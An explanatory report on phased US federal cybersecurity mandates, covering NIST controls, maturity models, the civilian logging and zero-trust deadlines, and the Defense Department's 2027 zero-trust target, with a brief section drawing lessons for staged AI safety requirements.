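# Phased Federal Cybersecurity Mandates and Their Lessons for Staged AI Safety Requirements

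## How staged security requirements work

A staged requirement starts small and becomes more demanding in steps, each triggered by a date or a condition. Since 2014 the US government has used staged requirements to improve the security of its own computer systems and those of its suppliers. It has graded agencies on a five-level scale, set them dated milestones and had defence contractors score themselves. It has also tried to have those contractors certified by outsiders (the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC) and vetted the cloud services that agencies buy (the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP). Governments and AI companies are now writing safety rules with a similar structure, and the federal record is rare evidence of how such rules work in practice.

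### Controls and catalogues

Nearly all of these programmes set their requirements in units called controls. A control is a single required security measure, such as multi-factor authentication, which makes users prove who they are with more than a password. The main list comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually cited as SP 800-53, defines security controls as safeguards or countermeasures that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information, which means keeping secrets secret, data unaltered and the system running.

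NIST compares this catalogue to a toolbox. FedRAMP's *Full Rev5 Control Reference* counts 1,014 active controls and enhancements (an enhancement is an add-on that strengthens a basic control) in 20 families, from 11 for planning to 139 for protecting systems and communications. An agency applies only some of them, starting from a ready-made selection called a baseline and adjusting it to the system. Federal law and White House policy make the catalogue mandatory for federal systems, except national security systems. NIST also updates the catalogue. In August 2025 it added three entries, one of them under flaw remediation, the catalogue's term for finding and patching faulty software.

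*Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations*, or SP 800-171 (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), contains a shorter list of requirements for contractors, derived from the larger catalogue. It is for private organisations that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive government information that is not classified. The requirements bind a company through its contract and cover only the parts of its systems that handle CUI or protect the parts that do. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) counts 97 requirements in the current third revision, down from 110 in the second. Defence contractors still have to meet the 110, according to *DOD Pauses CMMC 2.0 Implementation*, a 2026 note from the law firm Wiley. The lower count doesn't necessarily make the third revision less strict, because drafters can merge two requirements into one without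 asking for any less.

A security control can be in place without being effective. NIST considers a control effective if the organisation has implemented it correctly, it operates as intended, and it produces the desired outcome. Suppose a company configures multi-factor authentication properly, but its help desk will reset the second factor for any caller with a plausible story. An assessor who looks at the settings will find the control in place, but an attacker can still get in by calling the help desk.

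An audit of the Federal Housing Finance Agency illustrates this gap. The audit, conducted by the firm Sikich and published by the agency's inspector general's office (FHFA OIG, 2026), concluded that the agency had complied with the federal information security law but that its security programme was not effective. These findings can both be true because compliance and effectiveness are separate questions.

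### Maturity models

A maturity model is meant to give more detail than a checklist's yes or no for each item. It uses ordered levels to describe how fully and reliably an organisation carries out a set of practices.

The idea came from manufacturing by way of software. In 1979 the quality-management writer Philip Crosby published a grid of five stages in which companies adopt quality practices. Ron Radice and colleagues at IBM, working under Watts Humphrey, adapted it to programming. In 1986 Humphrey took it to the Software Engineering Institute, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University funded by the Defense Department. The federal government had asked the institute for a way to assess software contractors, at a time when projects were often very late and cost twice their budget.

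*Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) sets out five levels of maturity. At Level 1 (initial), success depends on the exceptional efforts of individual team members. At Level 2 (repeatable), basic project management lets a team repeat what worked before. Level 3 (defined) adds a written process for the whole organisation, and Level 4 (managed) adds detailed measurement. At Level 5 (optimizing), the organisation uses those measurements to keep improving.

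Paulk and colleagues attached some cautions that are easy to lose when a government copies the levels into a rule. Moving from Level 1 to Level 2 takes several years, and each further level takes about two. Skipping a level is counterproductive because a practice without its foundation tends to fail under stress, when the organisation needs it. In 1993, Paulk and colleagues had seen too few organisations at Levels 4 and 5 to generalise about them, so they filled in those levels largely by analogy with other industries.

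Security engineers soon borrowed the structure. A consortium produced the Systems Security Engineering Capability Maturity Model (copyright 1999), and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC issued a version as a standard (ISO/IEC, 2008). O'Reilly's *The Systems Security Engineering Capability Maturity Model* gives the premise that if an organisation can guarantee the quality of its processes, it can guarantee the quality of what they produce.

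That is a strong premise even for software. Paulk and colleagues distinguished between the results one can expect from a process and the results a project actually gets. In security the gap between the two can be wider, because an attacker looks for the one place where the process broke down. Failure is also harder to see, because a badly defended network can look fine for years, whereas a late software project is obvious on its delivery date.

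US agencies now live with a direct descendant of this ladder. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires an independent evaluation of each agency's security every year, usually by its inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog. The scoring guide is CISA's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency hosts and which the White House budget office and the inspectors general developed together. Its levels for patching look roughly like this:

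| Level | What the agency does about patching |
|---|---|
| 1. Ad hoc | Has no documented policy for fixing software flaws |
| 2. Defined | Has a written policy for finding, reporting, testing and fixing flaws, with time limits of its own choosing |
| 3. Consistently implemented | Follows the policy everywhere and patches critical flaws within 30 days |
| 4. Managed and measurable | Manages patching centrally, automates it for operating systems where it safely can, and collects reliable figures on how well patching works |
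| 5. Optimized | Automates patching for applications and network devices too, where it safely can, and examines software code more deeply |

The budget office regards Level 4 as an effective level of security. But the only fixed deadline on this ladder is the 30 days at Level 3. Levels 4 and 5 add tools and figures, and nothing in them shortens the wait. An agency could climb from 3 to 5 and go on patching its critical flaws on day 29. The bet is that an agency which measures and automates its patching will end up doing it faster and missing less, and that is a reasonable bet, but the level records the measuring and the automation. The bottom of the ladder has a similar oddity. An office with a fine written policy that it follows only now and then ranks above an office where one conscientious technician patches everything and has never written any of it down. (The model's answer would be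 that the technician may leave.)

### Dates and conditions

A level becomes a staged requirement once it has a trigger. A date trigger sets the same deadline for everyone, such as requiring all agencies to reach a certain level by the end of a certain year. A condition trigger applies the requirement when a particular event occurs. For example, a company that accepts a contract involving CUI must meet the requirements of SP 800-171, and a 30-day countdown begins when a scan finds a critical flaw.

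Fixed dates are predictable and unambiguous, and budget offices can plan for them. But they don't adjust to the danger or to the readiness of the people who have to meet them. Paulk and colleagues noticed that immature software organisations facing hard deadlines often give up quality to make the schedule, and that reviews and testing are among the first things cut. A security deadline encourages the same trade-off, and the lost quality is harder to spot.

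Condition triggers follow the danger more closely, but someone has to detect the condition, and that is often the organisation that will have to pay for the work it triggers. If a company never looks for critical flaws, its 30-day clock never starts. So the rule must also require organisations to look for the condition, and must define it precisely enough that two honest observers would agree on whether it has occurred.

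Some of the largest federal cybersecurity programmes with deadlines concern zero trust, a security design that checks every request and does not trust users or devices just because they are inside the network. Older designs mostly guarded the network's edge, so an intruder who stole one employee's password could often move freely once inside. Under zero trust, that password should give access to very little. This requires identity checks, device inventories, access limits and constant monitoring to work together, so it is much harder to verify that an agency has reached zero trust than that it has installed a particular patch.

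### Ways of checking

The cheapest check is self-attestation, an organisation's own signed statement that it meets a requirement. It scales to thousands of companies, and the signer knows the systems better than an outside assessor would. However, the signer also has the most to lose by admitting that the organisation doesn't meet the requirement.

In a third-party assessment, an outsider reviews the organisation, which usually chooses and pays the assessor. An outsider will catch things that insiders have stopped seeing. But assessors who become known for failing clients may lose business, so a programme has to supervise them to guard against leniency.

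Government assessment removes the commercial tie between assessor and assessed, but it requires skilled public employees, who are scarce. In practice, government and private assessment overlap. For example, Sikich, a private firm, conducted the housing-agency audit that the inspector general released.

Automated measurement uses software to read the state of machines directly and continuously, without relying on anyone's judgement. It misses whatever the software cannot reach. At Level 3 for hardware inventories, CISA's metrics measure progress towards having at least 80% of an agency's government-issued devices report to a central monitoring programme. A dashboard built on that figure could be all green without covering the remaining fifth.

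Adversarial testing means paying skilled people to attack the system and seeing how far they get. It comes closest to an outcome measure, which measures the result sought, such as resistance to a test attack or the time taken to fix an exploited flaw. It is also a sample, so a clean result means only that these testers did not get in with the time and permissions they had.

Most real programmes mix these. Even the 1993 software model began with a questionnaire that the organisation filled in, followed by a visit at which a trained team held interviews and read documents. Paulk and colleagues also found that visits differed according to their purpose, even though the model's levels stayed the same. The review was open and collaborative when a company wanted to find its own weak spots, but it was more like an audit, and the interviews went differently, when a contract award depended on the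 result.

### Theatre, gaming and Goodhart's law

"Compliance theatre" is work that produces evidence of compliance without reducing the risk that the rule addresses. People also use the term loosely for any paperwork they dislike, but the narrow sense is more useful. For example, a team might hold a monthly patching meeting with an agenda, an attendance sheet and signed minutes, after which nobody patches anything. This can happen even when everyone at the meeting is sincere.

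In checklist gaming, an organisation deliberately chooses its scope, wording or evidence so that a requirement counts as met when its purpose is not. Suppose an office has three old servers that it cannot patch. Shortly before the scan, it moves them to a separate list headed "awaiting retirement", then reports that 100% of the systems on its main list are up to date. The figure is accurate, but the unpatched servers are still running.

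An honest failure to meet a security deadline looks worse on paper than fraud. Suppose a team has 30 days to patch three servers. It installs the patch, but the patch breaks the payroll system, so the team removes it, misses the deadline and records the miss. The team would commit fraud if it reported the servers as patched, knowing they were not. A rule that punishes a recorded miss as harshly as a false report gives people a reason to stop recording misses.

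Gaming is not always easy to identify, because narrowing the scope can also be good engineering. Ross and Pillitteri expressly allow a contractor to put its CUI in an isolated part of the network and apply the requirements only there. That is sensible if all the CUI stays there. If engineers routinely email drawings containing CUI to colleagues outside it, the company's diagram and score stay the same, but it has very little protection. Differences in scope also make results harder to compare. Paulk and colleagues warned that two reviews of what looks like the same organisation can reach different results because one team looked at a whole division and the other at a single product line.

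Goodhart's law explains much of this. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it as a means of control. The law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." While nothing depends on the percentage of patched machines, a high percentage is a fair sign of a careful office, because being careful is the main way to get one. Once a contract or budget depends on the percentage, offices have a reason to find other ways to raise it, some of them much easier than being careful. High scores then come both from careful offices and from offices that used these other methods, and the percentage can no longer be used to distinguish them.

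Maturity models ran into a mild form of this problem almost at once. In 1987 the Software Engineering Institute released a questionnaire as a simple tool for finding weak spots in a company's process. By 1993 Paulk and colleagues were complaining that people too often mistook the questionnaire for the model. The White House budget office seems aware of the same danger in its own scale, since it encourages inspectors general to weigh the practical effect of a weak control over the "mere presence or absence of controls". That helps, but the more evaluators rely on judgement, the harder it is to compare agencies' scores. Outcome measures are also vulnerable, because a team under pressure to fix flaws quickly can close a ticket before the flaw is fixed.

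AI rules now face the same choices. The European Union's AI Act phases in its duties by date, while the frontier safety frameworks published by several leading developers work by condition, requiring stronger safeguards as models gain more dangerous capabilities. Both approaches require decisions about who runs the tests, whether a signed statement is enough, and what to count. A developer that tests its own model for a dangerous capability is in much the same position as a company that scans its own network for critical flaws, since a positive finding creates expensive work. AI also changes faster than the organisations the maturity ladders were designed for, so a two-year step is long compared with the time between models.

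Five questions will get most of the way into any staged programme:

1. What came in stages: the controls themselves, the level of maturity, the number of organisations covered, or the strictness of the check?
2. Who checked, and who chose and paid them?
3. What did they count: documents, controls in place, or results?
4. What happened at the deadline, both to those who met it and to those who missed?
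5. Did security improve, on evidence other than the programme's own score?

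## The civilian agencies' deadlines for logging and zero trust

In May 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity*. Foreign attackers had recently breached SolarWinds, a company whose network-management software much of the federal government used, and the order called for "bold changes" in place of incremental ones. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, turned parts of it into dated requirements for civilian agencies. In August 2021 it issued memorandum M-21-31, which gave them two years to improve their logging. In January 2022 it issued M-22-09, which gave them until the end of September 2024 to take their first steps towards zero trust. (The Defense Department has a separate zero-trust plan.)

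According to official figures, agencies fell far short of the logging mandate but almost completed the zero trust mandate. Much of that difference probably comes from how officials scored compliance with each.

### Four levels of logging

A log is a computer's record of events, such as who signed in, from where, and what they opened or changed. Logs help defenders notice an intruder and work out afterwards what the intruder did, but they don't keep anyone out. M-21-31 sorted logs by criticality, meaning how useful they are for detecting threats, and used those rankings to define four levels.

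| Level | What the agency logs | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EL0, not effective | Only some of the most critical events, or none | None |
| EL1, basic | All events of the highest criticality | 27 August 2022 |
| EL2, intermediate | Events of intermediate criticality as well | 27 February 2023 |
| EL3, advanced | Events at every level of criticality | 27 August 2023 |

Each level also had rules on data formats and on how long to keep the logs. *Moving the U.S. Government Toward Zero Trust Cybersecurity Principles* (Young, 2022) lists early priorities that included limiting access to logs, making tampering detectable, and recording DNS requests, which look up the network address for a name such as whitehouse.gov. EL2 added a standard log structure and the inspection of encrypted data, according to *Meet OMB 21-31 Memorandum Requirements with LogRhythm SIEM*, a guide from Exabeam, which sells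 logging software. Agencies had 60 days to assess themselves against the levels, as Federal News Network's *Another cyber executive order deadline looming for agencies* reported at the time.

When the two years ran out, three of the 23 large civilian agencies had reached EL3, none were at EL2, three were at EL1 and 17 were at EL0. These figures come from *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. They appear to be the last public count across the government. The Justice Department was at EL0, although its inspector general had given it the top rating for incident response the year before.

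If even one system fell short of EL1, the whole agency was rated EL0. One official told GAO that his agency had completed 98% of the EL1 requirements and was still at EL0. So the 17 agencies at EL0 may include some that had nearly finished and others that had barely begun.

GAO also reported on a related requirement that OMB scored as a percentage. Agencies had to put endpoint detection and response, software that watches individual machines for signs of attack, on at least 80% of their government-issued equipment by the end of September 2023. By August, 16 of the 23 had met the target. This was probably easier, since CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, helped agencies buy the software. But an agency that had covered 98% of its machines would also have passed.

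The logging requirements were also expensive. Seventeen agencies cited funding or resource constraints, 17 needed more storage, 12 had technical problems such as old systems, and eight were short of staff. One agency collected about 7 terabytes of logs a day and expected to need 70. Another estimated that compliance would take more than nine years without enough extra money for contractors.

Federal budgeting made the dates harder to meet, because agencies request money long before they can spend it. A request drafted in autumn 2021, just after the memo came out, would fund the year beginning in October 2022, after the EL1 deadline had passed in August. Two of the three agencies that reached EL3, the Department of Agriculture and the Small Business Administration, credited work they had begun before the memo. The third, the National Science Foundation, credited close coordination with its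 supplier and better licences.

GAO asked the other agencies when they would reach EL3. Seven expected to do so between fiscal 2024 and 2026, and ten gave no updated date.

### How the State Department caught a theft of email

In 2023, hackers backed by the Chinese state broke into Microsoft's cloud email service. They reached the accounts of more than 500 people, including the US ambassador to China, at 22 organisations, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Fortune (2024) took these figures from a report by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated the breach.

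The State Department noticed the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online intrusion before Microsoft did. In mid-June, a detection rule that the department had created and named "Big Yellow Taxi" set off an alarm. ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* explains that the rule analysed MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to the contents of a mailbox. Microsoft charged extra for that log, and the department had the premium licence, according to CIO Dive. A customer on a cheaper licence could have had the same intruder in its mailboxes but no such log to check.

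Lawmakers criticised Microsoft for charging for logs, and in July 2023 the company agreed to offer the better ones free. CISA and Microsoft tested the free version with a handful of agencies and later extended it to all of them, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). Microsoft's price change did more to give agencies these logs than two years of deadlines could.

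The State Department was at EL0 in August 2023, two months after it caught the hackers. Its level reflected how completely it collected logs across its systems, but was a poor measure of how well it used them. The department had caught the hackers with one well-chosen log and a rule written by someone who had thought about what to look for. The gaps in its logging still mattered, because the next intruder might have gone through a system with no useful logs.

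### A second attempt at the logging rule

OMB rescinded M-21-31 in May 2026. In *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, OMB director Vought (2026) credited the old memo with improving "foundational capabilities across agencies" but concluded that some of its requirements, such as keeping vast quantities of logs "without clear utility", had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

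The replacement, M-26-14, has five levels, numbered 0 to 4, and its deadlines run from the date CISA published a technical guide called the Logging Reference Architecture. CISA published it on 20 August 2026, according to *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026), so Level 1 is due on 18 December 2026, Level 2 on 16 February 2027 and Level 3 on 6 July 2027. Each update to the guide also sets new deadlines, giving agencies 60 days to return to Level 2 and 120 days to return to Level 3.

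Agencies now report the percentage of their systems at each level, so an agency that is 98% of the way to a level will no longer look the same as one that has done nothing. A single system still takes the level of its weakest element. The new model also gives more weight to using logs. At Level 3, logs must produce alerts that cover at least 70% of a baseline list, which includes changes to users' privileges and unusual behaviour. According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, CISA's guide also centres on whether an agency can use its logs to detect and reconstruct an attack.

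Agencies can still meet the new numerical targets with gaps in their logs. At Level 3, an agency must have 90% of a system's devices and software in a central inventory and the required logs for 90% of what is in the system's inventory. If those are the same inventory, the logs could cover as little as 81% of the system's devices and software. Each agency also writes the plan that determines which logs count, though the plan must meet the baseline and goes to OMB and CISA. The memo's minimum requirements include six months of immediately searchable logs, but Level 3, the highest level with a deadline, requires only three, so an agency could reach Level 3 on time without meeting the memo's minimum.

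Nick Leiserson, a former White House cyber official, objected that OMB cancelled the old rule months before the new guide and deadlines existed. He told CyberScoop (*White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging*, 2026) that this gave agencies a reason not to budget for logging for six months or more. His complaint is fair, since OMB could have kept the old rule in force until CISA published the guide.

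### The zero-trust tasks

M-22-09 listed tasks under five pillars (identity, devices, networks, applications and data) and, unlike M-21-31, had no levels of its own. Most tasks were due by the end of fiscal 2024, on 30 September 2024, though some were due earlier.

The main identity task was to give staff and contractors a login that resists phishing. In a phishing attack, someone builds a copy of a login page and tricks a user into typing a password there. Ordinary multi-factor authentication often fails against this because the user can be tricked into entering the one-time code too, which the attacker's software then passes to the real page. Phishing-resistant methods, such as government identity cards and security keys, are designed to detect the fake page and withhold the secret. Young told agencies to stop using text messages, one-time codes and push notifications for routine staff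 logins. To address the help-desk weakness, she also told them to make account recovery hard for an attacker to exploit, for example by checking identity in person or over live video.

Agencies had to encrypt DNS requests wherever the technology allowed and encrypt all web traffic, including internal traffic. Earlier federal rules had required encryption only for web services open to the internet. Agencies also had to plan how to divide their networks into isolated parts.

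One task gave each agency a year to choose at least one internal system of moderate sensitivity and make it fully usable over the public internet without a virtual private network (a protected tunnel into the agency's own network). This was meant to test whether the login, monitoring and access rules could protect the system without defences at the network's edge. The task suits a staged programme because an outsider can easily check whether staff can use the system from home, although checking that it's safe takes more work. However, agencies only had to do this for one system, and they could pick the easiest.

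Young also wanted agencies to go beyond "implementing and documenting security controls". They had to get experts to examine their applications by hand, hire outside firms to test them, and welcome the public's reports of flaws. This adversarial testing could have produced outcome measures, such as how often testers got in, but the memo set no targets for such measures.

### Tasks and stages

OMB organised the tasks around the Zero Trust Maturity Model, which CISA drafted in June 2021 and revised in April 2023. The first version has the same five pillars, divided into 31 functions, and rates each function as traditional, advanced or optimal. GAO's *Secret Service Has Made Progress Toward Zero Trust Architecture, but Work Remains* (2022) reproduces the ratings. Three of the functions show how they relate to the memo's tasks:

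| Area | Task in M-22-09 | Traditional | Advanced | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff login | Phishing-resistant multi-factor login | Passwords or multi-factor login | Multi-factor login | Identity checks that continue after login |
| Device inventory | Reliable inventory through CISA's monitoring programme | Simple list kept by hand | Automated tracking | Tracking across all environments, including cloud and remote |
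| Encryption | All web traffic, and DNS requests where possible | Very little traffic | All traffic to internal applications and some external traffic | All traffic, where possible |

The model describes gradual progress and has no deadlines, while the memo requires specific tasks by set dates. An agency that texts login codes to its staff could rate itself advanced for logins under the 2021 model and still break the memo's rule. An agency could also finish every task in the memo and remain well short of the model's optimal stage. OMB's *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2022) gives the goal as "a shared baseline of early zero trust maturity", and Young called the memo a starting point.

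So the memo's deadline was for a list of early tasks, and "meeting the zero-trust deadline" never meant having zero trust.

### The Secret Service up close

GAO's study of the Secret Service is the best account of how this worked inside one agency. M-22-09 was formally aimed at whole departments, and the Secret Service is part of the Department of Homeland Security, but GAO reasoned that a department could not finish many of the tasks unless its component agencies did.

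In February 2022 the Secret Service rated itself against CISA's model as traditional on six of the 31 functions, advanced on 24 and optimal on one. Six months later it had not reached EL1, the basic level of logging, because of administrative problems with the contract for a new tool. The ratings and the logging level measured different things, so this doesn't prove that the ratings were wrong. But anyone who saw only the 24 advanced ratings would have had little reason to expect the agency to lack basic logging.

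The Secret Service had written its zero-trust plan before M-22-09 came out, and the plan's four milestones covered only six of the 15 actions that GAO found in the memo. The agency was working on another seven and intended to take the last two. Some of the work depended on others. For example, the agency planned to encrypt its DNS requests through a CISA service but was waiting for that service to finish beta testing.

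One of the four milestones was to move to IPv6, a newer system of internet addresses that can also support better security. In 2010, OMB required agencies to make their public-facing servers work with it by the end of fiscal 2012. GAO checked how the servers were set up and found in August 2022 that the Secret Service's public email servers could not accept mail over IPv6, and that eight other public-facing systems were not using it either. Officials said they did not know why the upgrade had not happened by 2012, and blamed the more recent delays on stopgap budgets.

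GAO recommended that the Secret Service update its plan to include all its zero-trust work and finish its overdue move to IPv6. The agency updated the plan, and GAO confirmed this in January 2023, two months after the report. As of January 2026, more than 13 years after the original deadline for public servers, the agency had still not given GAO enough evidence to close the IPv6 recommendation. Updating a document is much quicker than changing a network, so a programme that counts both as completed actions will tend to record document updates first.

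### Who produced the good numbers

In September 2024, just before the deadline, the federal chief information officer, Clare Martorana, told a conference in Washington that the 24 largest agencies were "all in the high 90 percent range" and that the completion rate across government had risen from 81% to 87%. MeriTalk noted that she did not define precisely what the percentages measured. There seems to be no public record of anyone outside the programme checking them.

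One of the 15 actions on GAO's list was to put in place the logging described in M-21-31, and in August 2023, 17 of 23 large agencies had not reached even its first level (EL1). An agency that finished the other 14 actions but got no credit for logging would score about 93%. For every large agency to score in the high 90s, either nearly all of them had fixed their logging within a year, the measure gave credit for partly finished work, or it counted something else. Partial credit seems the most likely explanation. It is a reasonable way to score, and probably fairer than M-21-31's, but an agency 98% of the way to EL1 could get a zero under M-21-31 and nearly full marks under the percentage measure for the same work.

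The closest thing to an independent check came nine months after the deadline, in GAO's *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025), which covered a related programme, Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation. The Department of Homeland Security started this programme in 2012, and it gives agencies tools that report on the devices, users and data on their networks. The results go to a dashboard at each agency, which feeds a federal one at CISA. M-22-09 relied on the programme for its device inventories. GAO surveyed 23 large civilian agencies and found that 21 had not fully put in place the programme's tools for network security and data protection.

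Those tools were not on the memo's list, so an agency could finish its tasks without them. But networks and data are two of the five pillars of zero trust, and gaps there suggest that an agency could score in the high 90s without having mature zero trust. Several agencies told GAO they were waiting for guidance from CISA, which planned to produce a roadmap by the end of 2026, more than two years after the deadline.

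Sixteen agencies also told GAO that they had problems with their hardware inventories, such as the same device appearing twice. Seven had to correct the programme's data by hand before using it in their annual security reports, and three of them said they had to do so every time. When a target is set as a percentage of devices, inventory errors can change an agency's result even if the devices stay the same. Despite these problems, 15 agencies found the programme at least somewhat helpful for zero trust, and 22 said it had helped to reduce their exposure to attack.

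### What the deadlines changed

OMB does not appear to have rescinded M-22-09 or published final results for each agency. In early 2026, however, it withdrew two related memos on the security of software that agencies buy, moving away from a standard government-wide approach, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026). CISA's maturity model remains in use, and Vought's memo required the new logging guide to align with it.

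People who worked on these programmes argue that the deadlines did good even where agencies missed them. Sean Connelly, who led CISA's zero-trust work until 2024, told MeriTalk that pressure from the top made the effort different, with the national security adviser's team raising it with department leaders. Connelly had by then joined Zscaler, which sells zero-trust products. Funding followed too, with a former federal security chief putting the fiscal 2024 request for zero-trust spending at about $12 billion. In 2022, a central fund for modernising technology made large zero-trust awards to three agencies.

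Some of the better evidence for this view comes from Vought, who had little reason to praise the programme. He wrote that a previous administration's memo had improved agencies' basic capabilities, even as he was replacing it. Agencies that had missed every logging deadline also told GAO they had made progress since 2021, though they had more reason than Vought to say so.

It is hard to know how much of this the deadlines caused. The SolarWinds breach would have drawn money and attention anyway, and two of the three agencies that reached EL3 credited work from before the memo. The $12 billion is the amount requested, which may differ from the amount spent and doesn't measure improvements in security. None of the published figures shows that intruders found it harder to get in or that agencies caught them sooner.

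A deadline also leads agencies to spend money on whatever the rule measures. Under M-21-31, they paid to collect and store logs, including vast quantities that OMB later decided had no clear use.

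## The Defense Department's zero-trust target for 2027

The Defense Department (DoD) published its *Zero Trust Strategy* in October 2022. Every part of the department has until 30 September 2027 to reach the strategy's "target level" on its unclassified and secret networks. This deadline is three years later than the one in M-22-09, and the list of tasks is much longer. Unlike the civilian programme, DoD's has a published definition of what officials are counting, so readers can work out what a percentage means.

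### Ninety-one activities

Officials divided zero trust into seven pillars, 45 capabilities and 152 activities so that they could schedule it. DoD's *Zero Trust Execution Roadmap v1.1* (2024) assigns 91 of the activities to the target level and the other 61 to an "advanced level", which has a later date.

The target activities range from paperwork to rebuilding networks, as these examples from DoD's activity list show:

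| Pillar | Target activities | One example |
|---|---|---|
| User | 13 | Authenticate users at least once per session |
| Device | 14 | Block unmanaged devices by default |
| Applications and workloads | 12 | Make an inventory of approved software |
| Data | 17 | Label data by hand with basic tags |
| Network and environment | 10 | Divide networks into zones that limit an intruder's movement |
| Automation and orchestration | 13 | List the incident-response tasks that software could do |
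| Visibility and analytics | 12 | Write alert rules for common threats such as phishing |

The first version of the list, from January 2023, left many people unsure what each activity was meant to accomplish and who was responsible for it. DoD later added a responsible party and an "end state" to each target activity. Headquarters is responsible for all or part of 37 of the 91 activities. The components, which are the military services, agencies and commands that make up the department, are solely responsible for the rest.

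### What counts as finishing one

Data loss prevention software checks for sensitive files leaving a network and can either record the transfer or block it. Activity 4.6.1, "Implement Enforcement Points", covers installing it. An enforcement point is a place where the software can inspect data, such as a laptop or a mail server.

To complete the activity, a component must install the software at the enforcement points it has identified and set up a formal process for reporting any losses to its cybersecurity staff. In the end state, the software runs in monitor mode. A component can therefore complete the activity with software that would log an email sending ship drawings to an outside account but not block it.

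Software that blocks files from its first day will also block a lot of legitimate work, so engineers usually watch it for a while and adjust the rules first. Blocking comes with the next activity, 4.6.2, which is also part of target level. A component that finishes all 91 target-level activities should therefore have blocking switched on, but one that has finished only the first of these two can record its losses but not stop them.

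The component also chooses the scope, because it identifies its own enforcement points in an earlier activity. It can complete activity 4.6.1 even if it left a mail server off its list of enforcement points.

Activity 4.6.2 depends in turn on data tagging, since software can't reliably block sensitive files if nothing marks them as sensitive. Components need a department-wide standard before they can tag data consistently, so a delay at headquarters can hold up dozens of organisations.

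### On track, at 14%

Officials were confident early on. In May 2023 David McKeown, the department's senior information security officer, said the department was on track for 2027 (Clark, 2023, *Pentagon Cyber Official Provides Progress Update on Zero Trust Strategy Roadmap*). John Sherman, then the chief information officer, later told a symposium that "we are looking really good, on track", according to DoD. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that by May 2024 officials were trying to beat the 2027 date.

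In February 2025, the Defense Department's zero-trust office reported that the department had completed 14% of the target activities across 58 components (Lopez, 2025, *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters*). The office's chief of staff, Colonel Gary Kipe, said the department was doing well but was not "anywhere close to being done".

About 28 months had passed since the strategy came out, and 31 remained. To finish on time, components would have to complete activities more than five times as fast as they had until then.

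That may be less bad than it sounds. Components' plans weren't due until October 2023, and an activity presumably adds nothing to the total until it is complete, so a department with hundreds of half-finished projects could score very low and then climb quickly. But it is hard to see what "on track" meant in 2023 or 2024. Headquarters mandates only the final date. DoD calls the roadmap's schedule for individual activities "notional", and components set their own milestones. Since there was no published interim target, an official could say the department was on track without contradicting one.

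Kipe said that data tagging and a shared system for managing users' identities and access could delay completion. In November 2026, less than 11 months before the deadline, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs many of the department's networks, was still looking for a company to build a prototype of an enterprise identity system. DISA described such a system as the "critical first layer" of the department's zero-trust design, according to Mitchell (2026), in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*. Components may be able to meet some of the identity requirements by linking their own systems, but a prototype would need much more work before the whole department could use it.

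The department does not appear to have published a newer department-wide percentage as of 2026. In July 2025 the acting chief information officer, Katie Arrington, issued a directive that gave the zero-trust office formal standing and created the post of chief zero trust officer, MeriTalk reported. The department's official list, *Directive-Type Memorandums*, gave the expiry date of the directive, DTM 25-003, as 17 July 2026, though the department often extends such memos and planned to turn this one into a permanent instruction. Harper (2026) reported in *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* that the 2027 deadline still stood in November 2026, and called it "self-imposed". Congress had required a strategy and plans, but the department chose the date and could presumably move it.

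### What the auditors checked

The department's inspector general examined the programme in *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with the FY 2022 National Defense Authorization* (2025, DODIG-2025-090). The authorization act, passed in December 2021, required each component to submit a plan with a schedule, costs, measures of progress and any waivers it wanted.

Officials had already announced that they had received and approved plans from all 41 components, according to MeriTalk. The auditors selected 11 of what they counted as 45 plans and found that seven were complete and on time. Three lacked required elements and the fourth did not exist. (The counts of 41, 45 and 58 components are hard to reconcile, partly because some plans cover several organisations, so the missing plan may not have been among the 41.)

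The reasons are more informative than the score:

- The Defense Media Activity, which runs the department's news and broadcasting, did not have a full picture of its own IT equipment.
- The National Guard Bureau assumed that the Army's and Air Force's plans would cover its systems. It submitted its plan 107 days late, without a schedule or a list of what it needed to buy.
- The Defense Legal Services Agency submitted nothing because DISA hosts its main systems and it needed information from DISA.
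- The Defense Finance and Accounting Service was waiting for DISA to settle what Thunderdome would include.

Thunderdome is a package of zero-trust tools that DISA is building for other components to use. In January 2025 it covered 85 of the 91 target activities, which could save small agencies a lot of work. But DISA expected it to be fully operational only by fiscal 2027, the deadline year, so an agency that relies on it has little room for delay.

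The audit is useful evidence about planning, but it wasn't designed to measure whether any network was harder to attack. A component with a complete plan could still have done almost nothing to carry it out.

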